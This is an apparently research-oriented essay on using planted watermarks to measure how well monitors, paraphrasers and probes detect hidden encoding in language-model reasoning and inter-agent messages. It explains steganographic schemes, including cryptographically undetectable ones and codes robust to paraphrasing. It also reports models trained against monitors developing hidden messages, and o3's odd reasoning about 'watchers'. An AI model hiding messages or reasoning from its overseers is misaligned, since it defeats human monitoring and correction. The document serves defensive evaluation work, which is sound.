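# Planted watermarks as test signals for detectors of hidden encoding in language models

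## Why detectors of hidden encoding lack confirmed cases to be tested on

Some safety researchers worry that language models may come to hide information in their written reasoning or in messages to other AI systems, and have built detectors to catch this. But there are almost no confirmed cases of such hiding, so nobody can say how often the detectors would miss one. Watermarks might stand in for the missing cases. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts in machine-written text, mainly to establish where the text came from, and that can be detected with a secret key. The tester therefore knows whether a watermark is present and where. *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) used adapted watermarking schemes to test one defence. It is still unclear how much such a test reveals about codes that nobody planted.

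### How a text can carry a second message

A language model is a program that reads text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are common words or pieces of words, and *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) gives 100,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary size. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities, then the program adds it to the text and repeats the process.

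When a language model draws its next token from several plausible options, the choice can carry a hidden message. For example, if eight adjectives describe a large house equally well, two parties who have numbered them in advance can pass three bits through the choice of adjective (2³ = 8), while other readers see an ordinary description. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the choice can carry almost no information.

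A model could hide a code in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as working memory. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written tokens at some point, so the text is worth reading. But this doesn't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings, and Korbak and colleagues grant that tokens could carry meanings only the model can decode.

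Hidden encoding could also appear in messages between agents, which are models that act through tools and hand work to one another. Artem Karpov, who writes on steganography at the forum LessWrong, imagines a grammar checker that hides a message in the text it corrects, and a coding agent that hides one in the notes attached to its code changes. Unlike in a chain of thought, where the same model writes and reads the text, the sender and receiver here may be different models, so they need a shared code.

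### Watermarks, steganography, encoded reasoning and open ciphers

SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini models, is a good example of deliberate hidden encoding. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheme, which changes only the sampling step by biasing each draw in a direction that depends on a key. Anyone with the key can compute a score for a text and compare it with a cut-off to get a yes-or-no result.

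Steganography hides both a message and the fact that there is one. Karpov reproduces an experiment in which a model had to answer a question about the Fermi paradox while keeping track of which way an agent in a maze was facing. It opened sentences with N or S, for north or south, and the answer reads like an ordinary paragraph about aliens. GPT-4.5 did hardly better at the maze with this scheme than with no reasoning at all, so the example is more useful for showing what steganography looks like than for showing that it is dangerous. Watermarking is closely related to steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats steganography as, in effect, a watermarking scheme run repeatedly until it carries more than one bit. This similarity is much of the reason watermarks are appealing as test signals.

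In encoded reasoning, the text carries information that the model uses and a reader cannot recover. Roger and Greenblatt built a small example by training GPT-3.5-Turbo to guess a user's politics from an indirect clue about a presidential election and then agree with the user. The model had to open with one of 18 stock sentences, each standing for an election year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant 1972. Models trained this way matched their answers to the user's politics more accurately than models trained to answer at once. A control group that opened with random stock sentences showed no such gain, so the model was using the information encoded in its choice of sentence. Karpov objects that this is storage and not reasoning, since the model writes one value into the text and then reads it back.

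ROT-13 is an open cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to write its whole chain of thought in ROT-13. A reader may not understand the text but can see at a glance that something is unusual, which is why Karpov refuses to call ciphered reasoning steganography.

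Researchers define the terms for hidden encoding differently. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, reserve "encoded reasoning" for text that is illegible but not disguised, and they distinguish passing on a hidden value from computing step by step inside innocent-looking text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably. The broad sense is more convenient for testing detectors, because a detector should catch reasoning that readers can't recover, whether or not it is disguised. The narrower distinctions matter when someone claims that one kind of code can stand in for another.

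### The detectors and how to score them

The simplest defence is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the text to preserve its meaning and, ideally, remove any code. Paraphrasing can also serve as a test. If the first model does worse when it continues from the rewritten version, it may have relied on something in the exact wording. Earlier work found that rephrasing a model's reasoning on mathematics and logic problems made little difference, and Roger and Greenblatt conclude from this that models of the time were probably not encoding anything there. However, paraphrasing only removes a code if it changes the features that carry it. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, notes that a model trained with a paraphraser in the loop might learn a code that survives paraphrasing.

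A monitor reads the text, often along with the model's actions, and flags what looks suspicious. The monitor is usually another language model. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, for example, had GPT-5-mini rate how suspicious an answer was from 1 to 10.

Interpretability tools analyse a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, instead of its text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers trained on activations, could recover a secret from the final layers of models trained to leak it, with substantially higher accuracy than from the original models. Fang and Marks used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state into the word to which it gives the highest score. This often revealed the English word that the cipher encoded.

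Most of these tools produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The threshold determines the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

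A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages in the choice of synonyms and tried to destroy them by rewriting the texts. Rewriting every text prevented 103 of 104 messages from arriving intact. When they rewrote only the texts that a detector flagged, at a threshold meant to limit false alarms, they stopped one message. A lower threshold stopped more messages but also altered 35 of 104 clean responses.

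The trade-off between catching codes and raising false alarms gets worse when codes are rare. If 100 out of a million chains of thought contain a code, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Anyone planning to rely on such a detector needs to know both rates fairly precisely, and measuring them requires texts known to contain a code and texts known not to.

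### Why nobody can label the cases

Classical work on detecting steganography could proceed without confirmed cases. It defined a hidden message as secure when the text or image carrying it was statistically indistinguishable from harmless ones, and it detected insecure messages by measuring how far a suspect item departed from a known benign distribution. This method works if there is a large set of items that are certain to be benign.

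Anwar and colleagues point out that the procedure is circular for model reasoning. To assemble a set of benign traces, you have to remove the ones that contain a code, which requires the detector you are trying to build. Borrowing the set from another model doesn't help much, because normal reasoning differs a good deal between models and between training procedures.

In practice, researchers resort to judging whether a trace looks strange. Anwar and colleagues argue that this can miss a good code, which can look normal, and can flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training.

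The reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, shows how serious the problem is. According to OpenAI's system card, o3's model family was trained to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering, and some of what o3 wrote there is very odd. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes the passage "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Other passages are nearly normal. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports that in versions of the model from before its safety training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" came to refer more and more often to whoever might be checking or grading it. The same word changed its meaning as training went on. Finding these shifts took extensive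 manual review, because a sentence about watchers doesn't stand out the way a garbled passage does.

Is any of this a code? 1a3orn lists six possible causes:

- a new and more efficient language
- accidental habits that training rewarded because they happened to sit next to good reasoning
- filler that helps the model out of a rut
- deliberate obfuscation
- plain drift
- a conflict between different tendencies within the model

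Only some of these explanations would make the words a code in a sense that matters for oversight. One test is to delete the words, which should hurt performance badly if they are a working language and hardly at all if they are accidental habits. Jozdien, a commenter on the post who has studied illegible reasoning, warns that this test isn't quite clean, because a model forced to go on without its usual tokens is in an unfamiliar situation and might do worse for that reason alone.

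Researchers who have read many of these transcripts still disagree about them. In the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a 2026 essay, one side holds that training for correct answers makes a model's wording drift from ordinary English by default, and the other holds that o3 is an outlier produced by a clumsy training process. They also disagree about how legible DeepSeek's R1 is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1 and two other open models often mix nonsense phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then give perfectly coherent answers.

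If a monitor flags an o3 trace full of "vantage" and "illusions", no one knows whether to count the flag as a hit or a false alarm.

In the laboratory, models trained against monitors have developed ways to pass hidden messages and to reason in substitute symbols without anyone supplying the code. These cases are few and mostly small. According to Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text has not yet turned up in any production model.

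### The argument for planting signals

If confirmed cases won't turn up, a tester can make some. Put a watermark into a known set of traces, leave matching traces alone, run the detector on both, and count. The circularity goes away, at least for the plants, because the tester knows where they are. (It doesn't quite go away for the controls. If the model was already encoding something, some apparent false alarms would be real.) To get from that count to a claim about codes nobody planted takes an argument:

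1. In whatever the detector reads, the plant resembles a code that a model would develop by itself.
2. The detector does not have the plant's key.
3. Therefore the detector's hit rate on plants estimates its hit rate on emergent codes.

Roger and Greenblatt assume instead that the schemes researchers can build are at least as good as any a model could implement. If so, the amount of hidden information that survives paraphrasing in the tests is an upper bound on what a model could get through. The planted scheme doesn't have to resemble a real one for this bound to hold, but it must be at least as hard to remove. The bound limits how much information a model could hide, but it doesn't give a hit rate.

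Most of the trouble is in the premise that a planted signal resembles an emergent code, and the problem differs by detector. A monitor reads wording, so the plant has to disturb the wording about as much as an emergent code would. A paraphrasing test that looks for a drop in performance needs a plant that the model depends on, which rules out an ordinary watermark because removing it doesn't affect the model's performance. A probe needs encoding that happens inside the network, but a watermark like SynthID-Text enters at the sampling step, after the network has computed its probabilities. Fang and Marks worry that training the model on their planted cipher may have left its inner workings mostly in English, whereas a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly. The best evidence on this premise comes from comparing planted codes with studies of codes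 that models developed themselves.

A tester can easily withhold the key, but *MarkSec* (2026) describes watermark detection as a statistical test that depends on it, and how much a detector can find without it varies enormously with the scheme. Some schemes keep the distribution of the text close to that of unmarked text. A monitor could miss all of these and still be good at catching the cruder codes a model might develop by accident. Watermarks made of special Unicode characters are at the other extreme. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested six language models on ten of these, and all six detected StegCloak and correctly judged the original text to be unmarked. A high score on such watermarks is little evidence that a detector can find codes made of word choices. Watermarking theory and trials in which monitors are given watermarked text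 without preparation both bear on the no-key premise.

This conclusion could be checked directly by running one detector, at one threshold, on both planted and emergent codes and comparing the two hit rates. No published study seems to have done this. Dimgba and Williams come closest. Their trial used planted channels, fixed thresholds, clean controls and a rewriting step, but they built every code in it themselves, and they write that applying the results to other encoders and models requires independent evaluation.

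## What the theory of watermarks allows a planted signal to test

The way a scheme chooses tokens determines whether a monitor could find a planted watermark without the key. For some schemes, cryptographers have proved that no practical program could find it. For paraphrasing defences, the important property is how much of the watermark survives a rewrite, which a tester can estimate in advance.

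### The red-green watermark

The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the version with a secret key, the software takes four steps for every new token:

1. It feeds the key and the preceding token (or several preceding tokens) into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
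2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fraction γ of all tokens, often half.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token.

With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability goes from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives 99% to a red word and 1% to a green one, the green word only reaches about 7%. So "Obama" will still follow "Barack" whichever list it is on, and the watermark mostly affects choices where more than one word was already likely.

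To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model. A text of T tokens written without the key should contain about γT green ones, and the z-score measures how far the actual count G exceeds that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For example, suppose T = 200, γ = 0.5 and G = 130. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.24. If the formula's assumptions hold, an unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 cases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000.

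The watermark test assumes that positions are independent, which repeated text violates. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each repeated sequence only once corrects for this.

### SynthID-Text and averaging over keys

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, replaces the constant δ with a knockout tournament. As Dathathri and colleagues describe it, the software hashes the key with the preceding four tokens to get a seed, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom 0 or 1, called a g-value, for each round. In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own distribution, and the same token may appear more than once. It pairs them off and keeps the candidate with the higher first-round g-value in each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats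 this with the winners, using the g-values for each later round, until one candidate remains and becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates per token, so a practical implementation computes the resulting probabilities directly.

The simplest detector averages the g-values of all the tokens in a text over all rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5 and marked text somewhat more. *TextSeal* (2026) converts the sum of the g-values into a z-score the same way as for the red-green scheme.

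Unlike the red-green scheme, the tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over random keys. Suppose a single round has two possible words, "big" with probability 0.6 and "large" with probability 0.4.

- If "big" has g-value 1 and "large" has 0, "big" wins unless both candidates are "large". Its probability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.
- If the g-values are the other way round, "big" wins only when both candidates are "big". Its probability is 0.6² = 0.36.
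- If the g-values are equal, which happens half the time, its probability stays at 0.6.

The average is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, which holds for any number of rounds as long as each match has two competitors. Matches with more competitors give a stronger watermark but change the probabilities.

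Compare the red-green scheme with δ = 2, where one word has probability 0.9 and its only rival 0.1. Averaged over random lists, the likelier word falls to about 0.83. Red-green text therefore contains slightly too many unlikely words, and a monitor could in principle pick this up without the key. (It could pick up the same thing in unmarked text drawn at a higher temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random. A hit might mean only that the monitor notices odd wording.)

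The guarantee for SynthID-Text, however, is about an average over keys, and a tester normally uses one key for many texts. With a fixed key, the same four preceding tokens always produce the same preference. If "big" has probability 0.84 after a certain phrase, it has that probability every time the phrase comes up. Dathathri and colleagues deal with this by repeated-context masking, which turns the watermark off whenever the preceding four tokens have already served as a seed in the same response. The software can also remember contexts from earlier responses, but in most of their experiments it didn't. Without that memory, the bias returns in the next response, which makes responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied. A test that compares hundreds of responses might detect this, although a monitor that reads only one text has nothing to find.

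### What sets the strength of a plant

In the red-green scheme, the tester sets the watermark's strength through δ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues marked texts of about 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Using a threshold of z = 4, they detected 77% of the texts at δ = 1, 98% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5.

SynthID-Text has no δ in its distortion-free form. Its strength comes from the number of rounds, each of which has its own key in common implementations. More rounds give more evidence per token, but with diminishing returns, because each round uses up some of the entropy (how open the model's choice is). One version of the detector therefore gives later rounds less weight, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that returns diminish in the same way for all existing watermarks that stack several distortion-free layers.

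Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest drawing one of several secret keys at random for each text. Each text is marked as strongly as with a single key, but the keys' preferences for certain tokens largely cancel out when someone compares many texts. However, the tester has to try every key and raise the threshold, because each extra key adds another chance of a false alarm.

The strength of a watermark depends on the text's entropy as much as on any setting. In the first round of a tournament, a match between two copies of the same token can't favour a high g-value, so the winner's average g-value is 0.5 plus a quarter of the probability that the two candidates differ. With two equally likely words, the average is 0.625. When the model is 99% sure of one word, it is about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected for unmarked text. In one watermarked sample printed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues,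 the model reproduced a human sports report nearly word for word, and the sample's z-score was −1.13.

Low entropy could make it hard to plant signals in a chain of thought. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to have lower entropy, and that training on human feedback can lower it further. A trace made up mostly of algebra may leave the model few choices of token, so it can contain almost no signal even if the tester generates it with the watermark switched on. If a monitor doesn't flag such a trace, it would be unfair to count that as a miss.

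Text length is the easiest thing to adjust. In the worked example, 65% of the tokens are green, which gives z = 0.3√T for a text of T tokens. Reaching z = 4 takes about 178 tokens, and doubling the z-score takes four times as many.

### How rewriting dilutes the signal

A position in a marked text keeps its signal only if a rewrite preserves the token there and every earlier token used in the hash. If any of those earlier tokens changes, the detector uses an unrelated green list. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that the token then scores as if there had been no watermark. With γ = 0.5, it is green half the time.

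Suppose a fraction s of the positions survives and the length stays the same. The expected share of green tokens in the example drops from 0.65 to 0.5 + 0.15s, and the z-score becomes

z = 0.3 × s × √T

If only a quarter of the positions remain intact, z falls from 4.24 to about 1.06, well within the range of unmarked text. Because z grows with the square root of length, restoring it to 4.24 takes sixteen times as much text, or about 2,840 tokens.

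The survival rate s can be much lower than the share of words that a paraphraser keeps. If each token survives independently with probability 0.7 and the hash uses h earlier tokens, then s = 0.7^(h+1), because all h + 1 tokens must survive. This gives s = 0.49 when h = 1 and s = 0.17 when h = 4, as in SynthID-Text. The table shows the example plant at both rates.

| Rewrite | Surviving share s | z at 200 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
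|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.24 | 178 |
| 70% of tokens kept, hash reads 1 | 0.49 | 2.08 | 740 |
| A quarter of positions kept | 0.25 | 1.06 | 2,840 |
| 70% of tokens kept, hash reads 4 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 6,290 |

So the same paraphraser could look far more effective merely because the tester chose a longer hash window for the plant. The strength of the plant has a similar effect. The marked texts of Kirchenbauer and colleagues at δ = 2 averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200, which gives z ≈ 8.4. With s = 0.49, such a text would still score 4.1 and set off the detector, while the weaker plant in the table would not. A report that a paraphraser "removed the watermark" is therefore not very informative unless it also gives the strength of the plant and an estimate of s.

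A low z-score on one text doesn't mean the signal is gone, either. If a paraphraser leaves s = 0.25 in each of a hundred 200-token texts, a single text usually won't stand out, but the pooled texts have a z-score of about 10.6. This matters for detecting a model that leaks a little information in every message over a long period.

The independence assumption probably underestimates survival, because paraphrasers tend to leave some phrases alone and rework others completely. If the surviving 70% of tokens sit in long unbroken passages, s stays close to 0.7 whatever the window length. Experiments have measured what survives paraphrasing. The calculation also covers only signals in the choice of individual tokens. A code based on the order of a model's arguments might survive a rewrite that changed every word.

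### One-bit marks and longer messages

The watermarks described so far show only whether a text carries the mark. Researchers call these zero-bit watermarks because they contain no message beyond their own presence. A multi-bit watermark carries a payload, such as a user number or a date. The difference matters here because a model that hides its reasoning or passes instructions to another model would often need more than one bit.

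*BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to extend the red-green idea to carry a message. At each position, the keyed hash splits the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, and selects which bit of the message to encode there. The software favours the half that matches that bit's value. To read the message, someone with the key counts each token as a vote for 0 or 1 on the relevant bit and takes the majority for each bit.

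Dividing the text among several bits makes the message much more fragile than the mark. Suppose the earlier 200-token text, with 65% of its tokens in the favoured half, carries ten bits at about 20 tokens each. Each bit is read correctly about 91% of the time, so all ten are correct only about 40% of the time. After a rewrite with s = 0.25, the whole message is recovered only about 1% of the time. A test only for the mark's presence, pooled over enough text, would still detect it.

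A paraphrasing test can therefore fail by one measure and succeed by the other. Surviving traces matter if the aim is to prove that a text came from a certain model. If the aim is to stop two models from communicating, what counts is how many bits the recipient can still read, and this is also the quantity that Roger and Greenblatt tried to bound. (Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that the reader can repair mistakes, would let a sender trade length for reliability.)

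### Watermarks that no practical program can find without the key

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) proved in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that a watermark can be undetectable to every efficient program that lacks the key. The program may send any prompts, adapt them to earlier answers and compare the responses with those of the original model. A watermark is undetectable if the program is still at most negligibly better than guessing at telling whether the watermark is present. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

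The construction is simple for a model that writes in bits. To output a 1 with probability p, ordinary software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most p. The watermarked model instead calculates u from the key and the position with a pseudorandom function. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell these numbers from random ones, or the watermarked text from ordinary output.

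Someone with the key can recompute every u and check whether low values coincide with 1s. The detector adds ln(1/u) for each 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. The score averages 1 per bit in unmarked text and 1 + H ln 2 per bit in marked text, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the model's distribution over the next bit. The marked average is about 1.69 when 0 and 1 are equally likely and exactly 1 when the bit is certain.

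If the pseudorandom numbers were the same for every response, repeated prompts would reveal the watermark. The model therefore samples the beginning of each response with true randomness, and uses that beginning as input to the pseudorandom function once it contains enough entropy to be unique. If 128 bits are required and each token carries about one bit of entropy, the watermark would start only after about 128 tokens.

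If a tester plants this watermark and runs a monitor on the traces, the monitor is an efficient program without the key, so by the theorem it can't flag marked traces noticeably more often than clean ones. Its sensitivity must therefore almost exactly equal its false-alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.5. Even an excellent monitor would do no better than random guessing, so a tester can't learn anything about the monitor's quality from a miss. The same is true of a probe, since the activations depend only on the prompt and the text.

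Such planted signals can still reveal flaws in the trial itself. If a monitor finds the signals, either the key has leaked or the marked and clean traces differ in some other way, such as sampling temperature.

Christ and colleagues also prove that undetectability has limits. A program with unlimited time could detect a watermark by trying every possible key. And no watermark can be undetectable in text with very little entropy, because an observer can repeat the same prompt and count how often each response appears. Any watermark planted in a short, predictable piece of reasoning is therefore detectable in principle.

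*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extended the construction to whole messages. In one example, the model Llama 2 writes an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and the wording hides the initials "OZ" in ten bits. Zamir's method sends one symbol at a time, moving to the next once the score for some symbol passes a threshold. This avoids using a different key for each possible message, which would require 1,024 keys for ten bits and force the reader to test them all. The sender can run the decoder along the way and, if it misreads a symbol, send a "backspace" next. The amount of hidden text grows in proportion to the length of the response.

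Two models that shared a key could in theory use this method to exchange messages that no practical monitor would detect. It is unclear whether a model would develop such a sophisticated method by itself. However, rewriting the text can disrupt the hidden messages. Zamir notes that the method is not very robust to edits, and that a complete rephrasing should remove any watermark.

Christ and colleagues prove that users can remove any undetectable watermark if they can specify how a response begins. The user requests one token at a time, adding each to the prompt before requesting the next. At the GPT-4 prices of the time, an 8,000-token response would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

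A tester can't use an undetectable watermark to measure a monitor's sensitivity, but can use one to test a paraphraser, because the tester holds the key and can check how much of the watermark remains after the rewrite.

### The key as the answer sheet

With the key, the tester can confirm that a trace contains a signal, measure how strong it is and see how much survives a rewrite. The detector under test must work without the key, because the key would reveal the correct answer.

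The key can also leak through the watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that when the hash reads only one earlier token, an attacker can feasibly reconstruct green lists by counting which tokens tend to follow which. A classifier trained on labelled plants could learn the same regularities. If the test traces use the same key, the classifier's score will partly reflect how well it learned that key, so the tester should use new keys for the final test.

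*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) observes that any watermark that distorts the distribution is detectable, and the red-green scheme is one such watermark. Detectable here means only that some efficient program could find the watermark, perhaps after very many queries, so a monitor with a single trace may not be able to find it. When an unkeyed detector misses such a plant, it is fairer to compare it with the best keyless test available for the same plant and the same amount of text.

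Even tests designed to detect watermarks can miss an active one. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published keyless test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. The test repeatedly asks the model to copy a sentence ending in a string of digits and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the model's preferences shift with the digits. It detected ordinary SynthID-Text and did not flag the unmarked model. Desyatirikov then changed the software so that repeated-context masking also covered the prompt. The copied digits now counted as a context already used, so the watermark was switched off at the word the test examined, and the test found nothing even though the watermark was still active elsewhere. The test also largely missed a weaker watermark with a single tournament key, even with 1,000 samples for each combination of sentence and digits, while ten samples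 were enough with two keys. The same difficulty affects audits of deployed models, where the auditor doesn't know the settings.

A watermark's false-alarm rate can be higher than its nominal rate for some keys. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 keys for each scheme on unmarked text, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. For the red-green scheme, about one key in ten raised false alarms on more than 1.5% of web text. Some keys put common word pairs on the green list, so they produce high scores on ordinary writing. The averages over all keys looked fine, but a tester uses a single key, and its bias adds up when many texts are pooled.

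One disadvantage of SynthID-Text's more elaborate Bayesian detector is that it has no formula for how unmarked text should score, so the user has to set its threshold from examples. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web text and applied it to Python code, the detector flagged more than 1.5% of the unmarked code with every key, and over a third on average. Tests on reasoning traces run the same risk, because the traces may differ from web text as much as code does.

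For schemes that do have a formula, a much stricter threshold fixes the problem. If the average false-alarm rate over keys is 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. With this threshold, Dao and colleagues found no key with a rate above 1.5% for any of these schemes, and the red-green detector still caught 99.3% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. The stricter threshold reduced detection more for shorter passages. Unlike most providers of public detectors, a tester can also generate clean traces from the same model and prompts, score them with the chosen key, and replace the key if it raises too many false alarms.

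## How to design a trial with planted signals

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 watermarked traces. It may be detecting the watermark, or it may flag 90% of all traces. It could also be responding to a lack of rare words, if the watermarking software excludes some that ordinary sampling would allow. A trial can separate these explanations by running the same detector on several groups of traces, called arms. Every arm should use the same prompts, so that differences in topic or difficulty aren't mistaken for differences in encoding.

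### The arms and the errors they expose

The simplest arm is clean text from ordinary sampling. Its alarms give the false-alarm rate, and without it the 90 hits mean very little.

The sham arm is named after sham treatments in medicine, where patients go through a procedure without its active part. Sham traces pass through the watermarking code, but the software picks a fresh random key for every token and then discards it, so there is no consistent pattern to find. SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys, a property that *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) calls unbiased, so its sham traces should be indistinguishable from clean ones. If the detector flags sham traces more often than clean ones, the software has probably changed something else, such as the temperature or the set of tokens it samples from.

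With the red-green scheme, sham traces keep some of the distortion, because unlikely words come up slightly too often whatever the key. Suppose the detector flags 5% of clean traces and 60% of both shams and plants. The detector is responding to the excess of unlikely words, which shams and plants share. Without a sham arm, a tester would wrongly conclude that the detector had found the watermark.

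In the sham traces, the key has to change with every token. If it changed only with every trace, each sham trace would contain an ordinary watermark whose key nobody kept, and a monitor that reads one trace at a time would have the same task in both arms. Other ways of planting a signal need different shams. For instance, if the tester instructs the model to hide something, the sham needs a similar instruction that doesn't ask the model to hide anything, because a probe may respond to the instruction itself.

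Planting watermarks at several strengths, such as δ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, shows whether the hit rate rises with signal strength. If the rate stays flat, the detector is probably responding to something else. Varying the strength also shows where detection begins to fail, which is more useful than a single hit rate because nobody knows how strong an emergent code would be.

The planted signals should include some that are too weak to find in any one text. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes such watermarks, which allow an accurate estimate of how many texts in a population are marked but don't reliably identify any of them. A detector might miss a signal like this in every individual text and still detect it in a pool of them.

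Predictable traces carry little watermark signal at any setting. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a deterministic model leaves no room for a watermark. The tester should therefore score every planted trace with the watermark key and report the detector's hit rate by measured signal strength. Discarding the weak traces would be worse, because the remaining traces would have the least predictable wording and would no longer match the clean arm.

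### Where to put the signal

The remaining arms vary the kind of planted signal. A detector can only find signals in what it reads, and researchers have published watermarks for at least four places: the choice of tokens, the internal states behind the reasoning, an agent's choice of actions, and the non-text data that agents pass to each other.

Watermarks in the choice of tokens are the easiest to plant because they only require changing the sampling software. A text monitor can find them if they make the wording odd enough, and a paraphraser can remove them. A tool that reads activations has no special advantage, since the mark enters only during sampling.

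In *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues train a watermark called BiCoT into the model itself. The key is a secret direction v in the space of hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The "anchor" tokens are those to which the final answer is most sensitive, which in school mathematics are mostly digits. Training pushes the anchors' states to point along v and the states of other tokens to be perpendicular to it. If h is a state scaled to length one, the penalty is ‖h − v‖² for an anchor and (h·v)² for any other token. Other parts of the training keep the model's answers good. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 72.4%.

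To check for the BiCoT mark, the owner sends ordinary prompts, reads the probabilities of the 40 most likely next tokens and tests whether they shift as the key, a direction v in the model's activations, would predict. Before any tampering, this test caught every marked model that Lu and colleagues tried, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while a random direction in place of v did no better than chance. Lu and colleagues treat services that return only text as out of scope. A text monitor would therefore have little to find, and paraphrasing a trace would leave the source of the signal in the model's weights. A probe is the natural detector, though this would be an easy test because the training gathers the anchor states into a tight cluster. It's also unclear whether the model's accuracy depends on the signal, which a tester could check by removing v from the activations.

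BiCoT also shows why a trial that trains a watermark into a model needs a sham, which is a model trained the same way but without the mark. Lu and colleagues made one by removing the part of the loss that creates the mark, then compared it with an ordinary fine-tuned model. They describe the detector's AUROC of 0.12 as random guessing, but random guessing would give 0.5. The detector separated the two models quite consistently but in the wrong direction, so something else in the training had shifted the scores. A shift in the other direction would have looked like a detected watermark.

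*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides identifying numbers in an agent's choice of actions. At each step, the agent lists its possible next actions with a probability for each, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers computed from a key and the current situation. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the software takes the top action with probability 0.2, chooses evenly between the top two with probability 0.2, and chooses evenly among all three with probability 0.6. The top action's total probability is then 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the other two also keep their original probabilities. An even choice between two actions can carry one bit and an even choice among three about one and a half, so this step carries about 1.1 bits on average.

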